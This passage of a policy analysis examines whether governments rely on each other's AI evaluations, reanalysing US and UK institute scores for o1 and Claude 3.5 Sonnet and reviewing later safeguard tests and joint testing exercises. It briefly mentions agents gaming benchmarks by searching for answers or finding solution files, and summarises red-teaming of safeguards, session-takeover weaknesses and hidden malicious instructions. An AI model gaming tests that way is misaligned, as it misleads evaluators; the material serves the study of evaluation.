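For o1 on the American suite, p is 0.45 and N is 40, so the standard error is 0.497 ÷ 6.24, or 8.0 percentage points. The same calculation for the best reference model, which scored 35%, gives 7.6 points. Both match the published figures.

If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is √(8.0² + 7.6²), or 11.0 points. The gap is 10 points, or about 0.9 standard errors. On the British suite, the errors are 7.7 points for o1 and 5.8 for Sonnet, which combine to 9.6, so the gap of 10.3 points is about 1.1 standard errors. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. Neither o1 gap is that large, and the Sonnet gaps are smaller still, at about 0.8 and 0.2 standard errors.

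o1 was 10 points behind in one institute's results and 10 points ahead in the other's. That 20-point difference has an error of about 15 points, so it does not establish that the two test suites disagree. The safest reading is US AISI and UK AISI's summary, that o1 performed largely on a par with models already available, apart from an extra ability in cryptography.

### Comparing the models task by task

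Treating the scores as independent makes the comparison too cautious, because both models took the same tasks. Tasks that all models pass or all models fail add to the error of each score but don't help show which model is better. Comparing two models only on the tasks where their results differ removes most of this noise.

US AISI and UK AISI published the American results for each task, so anyone can compare the models this way. All five models solved 11 of the 40 tasks, and no model solved any of another 22. Their results differed only on the remaining seven, all of which o1 solved, for a total of 18. The upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, which tied as the best reference models, each solved three of the seven.

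Compared with either of them, o1 was ahead on four tasks and behind on none. This reduces the standard error of the gap from 11 points to about 5, so the 10-point lead is roughly two standard errors. With so few tasks, a simpler calculation is more trustworthy. If two models were equally good, each task on which they differed would be like a coin toss, and four tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. This is better evidence for o1 than the headline scores, but it is not conclusive.

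Pass@10 also adds some luck to the score, because one success in ten attempts counts as much as ten. o1 solved two of its 18 tasks only once. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, so o1 might well have solved one or two fewer tasks in another run.

Two released models swapped order when US AISI reran them on the same suite about a month later. In November, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 tasks and the June version solved 14. In December, when US AISI used both as reference models for o1, the upgraded Sonnet solved 14 and the June version solved 13.

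The result in cryptography is firmer. o1 solved three tasks that no other model solved, all in cryptography, and it solved one of them in all ten attempts, which luck cannot explain. UK AISI found no task in vulnerability discovery or exploitation that only o1 could solve, so a government that relied on the British tests alone would probably have missed this ability. The finding is small, and the puzzles are far from a real attack, but it is the clearest case in either report of one institute's tests detecting something that the other's did not.

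The same check is not possible for the British results, because the o1 report has no table of results for each task in the UK suite. In the case most favorable to the claim that o1 was weaker, it failed three tasks that Sonnet solved and solved none that Sonnet failed. Even that would be weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The Sonnet report suggests that such differences run in both directions. The upgraded Sonnet completed four tasks that the June version and GPT-4o both failed, one of them at apprentice level. If the other three were among the 29 easiest, the June version must have solved one that its successor failed, since the overall gap was only two tasks.

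The evidence on the models' limits is much clearer. No model in either exercise solved an American task that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes, although 16 of the 40 were that hard. Both institutes also said that their tests might understate what the models could do, so a partner should read these scores as a minimum. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, and UK AISI said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's abilities in the time it had.

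### Mistakes in the published figures

Anyone who relies on a partner's report also takes on its mistakes, and these reports contain several. The most important concerns o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks in the British cyber suite. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives 46% in its summary of findings, equal to Sonnet, the best reference model, but 36% in its results section, ten points behind. The public summary also gives 36%. The results section counts 13 apprentice tasks, and six out of 13 is 46%, while no whole number of tasks gives 36%. The lower figure also appears as o1's score on the apprentice vulnerability discovery tasks alone, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. If so, o1 matched Sonnet, and the figure most readers saw was wrong.

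The American software results contain smaller errors. The text of the November report gives the best reference model 48%, but that model's results for the nine tasks average 46%. The December report describes nine tasks but lists and averages results for only eight. The changes in method between the two exercises matter more. US AISI gave agents up to 60 steps and five attempts at each software task in November, and up to 100 steps and ten attempts in December. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on these tasks in the first report and 49% in the second. Comparing o1's December score with Sonnet's November score would show a nine-point gap, but the December report has the two almost level.

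This suggests no more carelessness than one would expect from two teams writing quickly about a model that was about to go on sale. But a government relying on their evaluation needs the results for each task and someone who can use them to redo the arithmetic.

### Whether either institute relied on the other

One institute would have relied on the other, in the medicines regulators' sense of the word, if it had left out a test because its partner was running it or had based a decision on its partner's result.

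There is fairly strong evidence that neither institute left out a test. Both tested both models in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and both tested Sonnet's safeguards. Their cyber tests also overlapped. US AISI noted that its tasks mainly tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are two categories in the British classification of skills.

The gaps in the testing, more than the overlap, suggest that the two institutes were not dividing the work. UK AISI did not assess social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or the writing of malicious code, and US AISI listed both as future work. If they had been dividing the work, each would presumably have taken one of these subjects. Likewise, only UK AISI had experts guide Sonnet through tasks that it had failed alone, and US AISI listed more probing of this kind as future work instead of treating the British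 results as enough.

Some evidence suggests that the two institutes relied on each other's work. "Complementary" may mean that they planned their tests to fit together, and they say that they worked together on interpretation, so one institute's results could have changed how the other interpreted its own. In biology, the least certain case, UK AISI may have covered dangerous subjects that US AISI left out by agreement. Governments have the most reason to want a division of labour in this domain. Nothing published confirms or rules out such an agreement.

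US AISI did run its cyber and software tests on UK AISI's Inspect software, and in its safeguard tests it reused attack material that UK AISI had developed or adapted. But it ran the tests itself and scored the answers with its own grader, so it borrowed methods without relying on UK AISI's results. The shared attack material made the two safeguard findings less independent, because two teams that try the same attack will agree more often than two that each invent their own. Their agreement that Sonnet's safeguards were weak is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be, even though each team also used material the other did not.

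Neither institute approves models, so there was hardly a decision that could rest on a partner's result. In both technical reports, the institutes stated that their results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release", and they called the findings preliminary and partial. The developers decided when to release, and they had both institutes' initial findings beforehand. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's account of its safety work, mentions that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model but notes that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing after describing the safety evaluations the company ran under its own policy. Neither passage shows that a government result changed a release.

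An earlier case looks more like reliance from the outside. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that UK AISI alone had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and that, according to Anthropic, the US institute had received the results. But there is no sign that US AISI dropped a test of its own as a result or used the findings in any other way, and four months later it tested the upgraded version itself.

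The June results may not have been very informative anyway. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that UK AISI probably had only shallow access to the model, because Anthropic would otherwise have said so. If this guess is right, the American institute received findings from a test that could easily have missed dangerous abilities.

By the test set out above, the late-2024 exercises were joint evaluations with some shared methods. The public record contains no case of either government relying on the other's results, so the exercises are not proof that allies already accept each other's tests. They show that two governments can coordinate access to an unreleased model, agree on a common format and publish together within a month of the model's release.

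### What the public record leaves out

Some of the missing facts would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to copy the arrangement:

- **Time and cost.** The institutes tested during "a limited period of access", and they did not say how long it lasted or how many people took part. They also did not say how much time Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff spent on it. The exercises therefore provide no evidence on the developers' complaint about repeated demands.
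- **Planning.** There is no account of how the institutes chose their tests or whether they discussed who should cover what. Such a document would settle whether the overlap in cyber was a deliberate check or simply what each institute had ready.
- **What each institute saw.** The reports do not say whether US AISI received the unpublished British biology findings. If it did, two close allies were able to share what they would not publish, and a third government might hope to join them. If it did not, even this partnership had limits on its most sensitive subject.
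- **Effects on the developers.** Nobody has published the initial findings that the two companies received, or a list of changes that followed.
- **Official use.** Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Any of these agencies might have acted on the results, British ones included, without saying so.

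Because of the last of these gaps, a government could have relied on its partner's results without the public knowing. A ministry in London, for example, might have read the American biology results and decided that it needed nothing more. Outsiders can say only that no published decision depended on a partner's test, and that the two institutes designed the exercises so that no decision had to.

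## How governments use each other's results in practice

Since the late-2024 exercises, governments have tested models together again, signed separate agreements with the same developers, read each other's published findings and announced new partnerships. As in 2024, these activities amount to reliance only if a government left out a test because its partner was running it, or based a decision on its partner's result. No government involved has publicly said that it did either, although in two cases the evidence doesn't rule it out.

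### The 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

In 2025 the American and British institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic again, this time mainly on safeguards and product security. The US centre, then called CAISI, did its part "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The two institutes worked together differently at each company.

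The institutes tested OpenAI's systems for different risks. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access, attacked the released product, and found two new weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It began in May, before either was public, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

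This apparent division of labour is the nearest thing to reliance in the joint work. CAISI relied on its partner if it left the biological safeguards alone because UK AISI was testing them, but neither institute has said that this was the reason. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI matched each team to its expertise. OpenAI describes two projects with separate origins. CAISI's grew out of more than a year of testing what OpenAI's models could do, including in chemistry and biology, so CAISI had not left the whole subject to UK AISI. UK AISI's project was open-ended, and OpenAI did not tie it to any one launch.

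Both institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards, and neither relied on the other to do it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that "each organization evaluated" several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They did so under separate agreements with the company, and on some models before release. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" with finding most of the weaknesses but doesn't say which institute found which. Separate lists of findings would have helped to show how much a second tester adds.

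CAISI first thought that attackers could not use the two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, but later found a way to combine them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. An ally that had received only the first conclusion would have believed the product safer than it was. UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it after each round, so a result from June might describe protections that OpenAI had replaced by August. A government relying on that result would need to know which version UK AISI had tested.

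Outsiders also learned less than they had in 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI published long technical reports with scores. In 2025 the companies wrote the detailed accounts. NIST's announcement and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both referred readers to the companies' posts. Even the report that UK AISI considered OpenAI's protections substantially stronger comes from OpenAI. It is probably accurate, since the institute welcomed the post, but a third government that used it would be relying on the tested company's account of the test.

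### Separate agreements with the same developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other US agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which would probably limit which allies could see the results. NIST mentions information-sharing but does not say whether CAISI would use a foreign institute's findings.

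Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI together, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It will work with CAISI on more systematic ways of attacking models to find weaknesses, including shared datasets and procedures. Its work with UK AISI will cover testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft expects to work with both institutes on testing its frontier models. The UK agreement therefore adds a second tester, and Microsoft did not suggest that either institute would accept the other's results.

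McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to testing in both the United States and Britain. The official announcements do not support this for xAI, since NIST described only the American agreements and Microsoft described only its own. The AI Security Institute's website lists a research memorandum between Google DeepMind and the British.

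A developer's promise of testing does not guarantee that a government sees a model before the public does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and took more than a month to publish a 17-page document on its safety tests. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them, TIME reported. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company had shared the model with UK AISI, but the company said it did so only after the release.

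The dispute became political. In July, Feryal Clark, answering a parliamentary question for the science department, which runs UK AISI, said the government expected all signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking those commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

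One of the best-funded institutes in the world had no result of its own when Google launched a major model. There may have been no American result to use instead, since CAISI did not announce its agreement with Google DeepMind until more than a year later.

Whether duplicate access is growing depends on whether one counts agreements or tests. By May 2026, four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind) had some arrangement with both institutes. In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested models from only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has continued to give UK AISI separate access, and its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 has a section on UK AISI's tests of cyber safeguards.

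The published totals for the American and British institutes do not show how often both tested the same model. NIST gave the number of evaluations by the American centre without naming the models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counted models instead, and put the British total at 16 or more, including three frontier models tested before their public launch.

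A government's access to models can also shrink. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI while similar American bodies had access (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*; Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*; both citing the Financial Times). More developers now deal with both governments, but they still decide who gets access to each model.

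### The British findings on Mythos Preview

Governments had their best opportunity so far to use another government's result in April 2026, when UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the restricted model. According to The New York Times, no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing.

UK AISI judged the model a significant advance over earlier ones, when hacking ability was already rising quickly. The Decoder reported that the institute could not say with certainty whether the model could break into well-defended systems. In the weeks before a New York Times reporter visited in May, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need.

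Anthropic had government test results before other governments could read any. The company says in its system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, that it gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, "including government organizations", and used their results in its overall risk assessment. The passage does not name these organisations, but the British timetable suggests that UK AISI was one. Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict the model to what its own tests showed about hacking.

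European governments had much less access to Mythos. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The European Commission's AI Office was in regular dialogue with Anthropic, but Politico got no answer when it asked whether the office had access to Mythos. If The New York Times is right that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, the office had none.

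Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, which would have triggered binding obligations. But EU guidelines count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, so the Commission may have had a legal argument that the obligations applied. Its spokesperson said it was examining the implications.

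The British report was one of the few independent sources of evidence for these governments, so they had strong reason to use it. Security experts cited it widely, but neither The New York Times nor The Decoder names a foreign government, central bank or agency that cited or acted on it. The Decoder reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the findings had already led to action, but Britain was acting on its own institute's test rather than a partner's.

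In June 2026, Britain and Canada issued a joint warning through the cyber security partnership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It called on organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada had no reported access to Mythos Preview, so it must have based its warning at least partly on what others had found. Its source could have been the British report, but it could equally have been American tests or the developers' own publications. The Cabinet Office does not say which.

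Suppose that a German ministry did privately base a decision on the British report. That would meet the test for reliance, but the ministry would be much worse off than one with an agreement:

- It would have no right to the result. UK AISI could have kept this one private.
- It could not ask for more. People who defend government networks would most like to know whether the model can beat strong defences, the point on which UK AISI was unsure, and a published report gives its readers no way to request another test.
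- Nobody would have to tell it when the finding went out of date. The April report covered Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, by June.
- It would have given up nothing, because it had no access and therefore no test to drop. Its choice was between a foreign result and no independent result at all.

Some governments have responded to British testing by copying Britain's institute. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told The New York Times that it had become a template for others. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia the year before Australia's centre opened. Copying the institute makes sense if the aim is to gain access to developers. The Decoder attributes Britain's early access to its technical staff and relationships, and argues that Europe has no counterpart at the same level.

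### The texts of autumn 2026

Britain signed or announced three arrangements in about a month, but no government promised in any of them to accept another's test results. Britain renewed its partnership with Canada on 13 October. On 9 November it joined the Paris call, whose final text and signatories are listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

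| Arrangement | On testing | On results | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada, 13 October | Regular exchanges on methods; "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | More information-sharing, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes channels | Political announcement that renews a 2024 partnership |
| Paris call, 9 November | A common framework, with shared standards and tools | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format; a public repository | Political declaration, open to new signatories |
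| UK–Norway, 12 November | Sharing of best practice | Exchange of knowledge about models' abilities and risks | Creates no rights or obligations |

**Canada.** Canada and the UK have so far agreed only to explore "coordinated evaluations", which could mean testing the same model together, dividing the tests, or just agreeing on dates. Only dividing the tests would lead them to rely on each other's results. They also want common standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", but this concerns how organisations protect AI systems, not whether Canada would accept a British score.

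The promise to use Five Eyes channels matters more. An intelligence channel is a natural way to send the pre-release results that Thurnherr would reserve for trusted allies. Canada could see findings that UK AISI would never publish, unless a developer's confidentiality terms prevented UK AISI from sharing them. If Canada relied on such a finding, the public would probably never hear of it.

British and Norwegian ministers committed only to "explore collaboration", within each country's laws and available resources. UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share best practice on testing, partly through the two countries' cybersecurity authorities. Their exchange of knowledge about what advanced models can do might include test results, but nothing obliges Britain to send any or Norway to use them. This is a modest gain for Norway, which is unlikely to get its own access to unreleased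 models.

Nine governments signed the Paris declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some early reports listed only six of the governments and left out Britain and Japan. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold benchmarking tools, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols.

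This is the most concrete promise in the three texts. A common format would make it easier for a government to compare two institutes' reports, and even a country with no institute could consult the repository. But the repository will have the least on biological weapons and hacking, where governments most want help, because those results are usually sensitive. It may also hold few detailed red-teaming protocols for the same reason.

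The repository may also lack American results. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta, BetaKit reported. The US centre has therefore not promised to put any of its more than 40 evaluations into the repository. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the European Union had no official representative on the list of participants, so the declaration does not commit the Commission's AI Office to publishing in the common format either.

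The developers promised to support testing by independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives no government any new access. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. The criticism is fair on enforcement, because the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no penalties for breaking them, according to Libnanews (2026).

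The signatories also left oversight with each country. Companies are to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so a government could adopt an ally's standard and still judge for itself whether a model met it. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges between countries on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government with this view is likely to want its partners' findings as evidence but to resist any rule requiring it to accept them.

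France and Germany announced a partnership in July to cooperate more closely on AI safety and development and complement EU and UN frameworks, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The article's summary does not mention any exchange of test results.

Britain is a party to all three autumn texts, and Canada and Norway also signed the Paris declaration. UK AISI is the obvious partner for any government in this group that wants to rely on another country's testing. But even if Norway negotiated excellent terms with Britain, it could still receive no results for a model that the American developer had chosen not to share with UK AISI.

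## Checking whether two institutes' results are comparable

Two institutes' results are comparable if a government would make the same decision whichever it received, even if the scores differ. In the joint tests of o1, the American and British cyber results pointed in opposite directions, but the gaps were small enough to be noise. Matching scores can also mislead, for example if one institute tested a weaker version of the model but gave it better prompts.

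A government should therefore start from its own decision and write down the score at which it would act. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which results would change the next step. The government can then work down the table below, asking whether each difference could move the partner's score across that threshold. The order matters because comparing graders is pointless if the partner tested a different model. If the partner cannot supply a document, the government should treat that point as unknown and not assume a match.

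| What may differ | How it can shift the result | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | An early or compressed version scores lower, and active safeguards turn ability into refusals | Run logs with the version, host, date and safeguard settings |
| Task set | Easy tasks, or tasks the model saw in training, raise the score | The tasks, or an account of how the institute wrote and checked private ones |
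| Prompts | Clearer instructions raise the score | The full prompts and a record of the versions tried |
| Agent design | Poor tools or error handling lower the score | The agent's code and version number |
| Attempts and budget | More attempts raise any score that needs only one success, and tight limits cut the model off | The test protocol, with limits and the counting rule |
| Grading | A lenient grader passes unsafe answers | The grader's instructions and a comparison with human marks |
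| Human baseline | Less skilled or worse-equipped people make the model look stronger | An account of who took part, with what tools and how much time |
| Reporting of uncertainty | Small test sets produce gaps that are only noise | The number of tasks, the result for each, and the method for the margin of error |

A short public report will rarely contain all of this. The two most useful documents are the protocol, which sets out every step of the test, and the logs, which record what the model received and wrote. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the test and any AI grader, along with the settings and the exact version of the code.

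Two institutes may be testing models of different ability even if the name and version number match. They may use different hosts, and a company that hosts a model can limit how much text it can take in or compress it to save money. The public also uses models inside applications, which may add filters or tools. Network members have not settled how to test whole applications, so a government should not assume that a partner's score for a model applies to a product built on it.

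Agent design includes which files and websites the agent can access. Models sometimes get a high score without solving the task, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. An institute that allows internet access may therefore report a higher score than one that blocks it, and the reason would be visible only in the transcripts.

The human baseline affects only how to interpret a score. Solving 10% of the tasks may be weak or alarming, depending on how many a trained person can solve. The Canadian institute gives an example of uncertainty in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly is not necessarily better.

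### The 2024 pilot: three institutes and one model

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the Network has published three joint testing exercises. The first is the most direct test of comparability because the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). They needed no special access because the model is open.

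The institutes used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model invents answers. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes accepted that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, because they wanted to study the testing process, not the model.

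| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | How the software extracted answers, and limits on their length |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Prompts |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they debugged the code, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, so about six in ten of the errors in its first result came from the testing rather than the model.

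The UK's score still differed slightly from the other two. If the published margins are standard errors, the 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores is about two standard errors, so it may be real. The UK's use of different worked examples is a plausible cause. The remaining gap would hardly matter to any decision, though the original gap might have.

The SQuAD2.0 gap was larger, but no institute had made a mistake. US AISI had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The UK and Singapore institutes gave it basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore included four examples and the UK none. US AISI's F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, was 9.4 points above the UK's and 5.2 above Singapore's. Because US AISI changed both the reasoning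 and the instructions, it is unclear which helped more.

A government that received only one of these SQuAD2.0 scores would need to know what the tester was trying to measure. The American score is the best guide to what the model can do when someone works to get good results from it, which matters most for dangerous abilities. The British score is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get. The institutes dealt with this by reporting a range of scores across the prompting strategies.

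Only US AISI ran the third benchmark, so there were no results to compare between institutes. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. US AISI wrote the worked examples in English for all 14 languages, which may have contributed to the gap.

The pilot suggests that institutes can explain why their results differ, but that doing so takes a lot of work. Three well-qualified teams met every week to reconcile their results on easy public tests of an open model. They could also read each other's code and transcripts, which would be harder with an unreleased model covered by a developer's confidentiality terms.

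### Ten languages, with one institute running most tests

The second exercise, from early 2025, examined whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's instructions. Institutes in other countries translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in their own languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Japan and Australia also ran independent tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but a slightly different computing environment.

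On average, human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Protection against attempts to bypass instructions was the weakest category, with some languages scoring about 50% on at least one model. English scored below the best other language on privacy protection, by 8 points on one model and 14 on the other.

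The most important finding for comparing institutes is that marks depended partly on whether an AI model or a person graded the answers. An AI model marked every answer first, and people then checked the marks. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise set out to measure. An institute that used only the AI grader and one that used only people could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same answers.

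Human judgement also depends on where the judges live. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A safeguard score that is accurate under a partner's law can therefore be wrong under the law of the reader's country.

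Each published result comes from a single run, and most languages had few human judges. Vij and colleagues checked three runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough. Random variation is therefore less likely to explain the results in those languages, but every run could still share the same mistake.

### The exercise on agents

The Network tested agents in its third exercise, published in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The United States is not listed as a participant in that paper or in the report on languages, so the pilot is the only Network exercise with American scores to compare.

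To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or requests so vague that the agent could leak something by accident. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no real effects.

The agents passed far less often than the chatbots in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. One averaged about 46% across languages and the other about 23%. To pass, an agent had to refuse harmful requests outright, but refusing a harmless one counted as a failure. In the vague tasks, being unable to use the tools also counted as a failure. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks, so a low score partly reflects a lack of skill. A partner that counted only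 harmful actions as failures would rate the agents as much safer from the same transcripts.

Grading was less reliable than before. One AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, people recognised a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious, but the AI graders marked it as benign. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so a government could not correct a partner's AI-graded scores by subtracting a fixed amount. People also disagreed with each other. Some readily marked a hard case as impossible to judge, while others forced it into a pass or a fail.

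In a 2026 follow-up, the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested agents on 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They again noted that automated and human graders may disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently.

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (the 40-task suite that US AISI had used in 2024) and Intercode (79 tasks). Each team first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The teams then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

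The choice of benchmark mattered most, and Cybench was much harder for both models. Neither changing the agent's prompt nor removing one of its main tools had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

A government should not conclude from the hacking exercise that a partner's prompts are unimportant. The teams made modest changes, such as telling the agent to reason step by step, and the models solved so few Cybench tasks that worse settings could hardly lower their scores. The pilot tested different things, and there prompts moved a score by more than nine points.

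One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped. Seah and colleagues concluded that the model was wasting tokens on unproductive approaches. This result probably applies to these two models and not to hacking agents in general, because UK AISI has separately published evidence that bigger budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks.

The counting rule can matter more than any of these settings, and a score is almost useless for comparison without it. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others. Pass@10 counts each of these tasks as solved. Averaging over all attempts counts each task only for the share of attempts that succeeded, from one in ten to nine in ten. Switching from the average to Pass@10 would therefore raise this model's score by about 6 to 51 percentage points, with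 no change in the model's behaviour.

Running more attempts made the average more stable, but going from five to ten barely reduced the uncertainty.

### Taking part and being able to repeat a test

The list of participants in a joint exercise overstates how many institutes could reproduce the results. Adan and colleagues coded each member's documented role and found that the institutes that led the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya moved from judging answers in the second exercise to writing tasks and tools in the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

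Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show Kenya was unable to run the tests. But a government that wants to check a partner's score needs someone who can run the model and read the logs. Translating or judging answers in an exercise helps a government prepare to read a partner's results, especially in a local language, but it does not prove that the government could reproduce them.

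### What the July 2026 best-practice document settles

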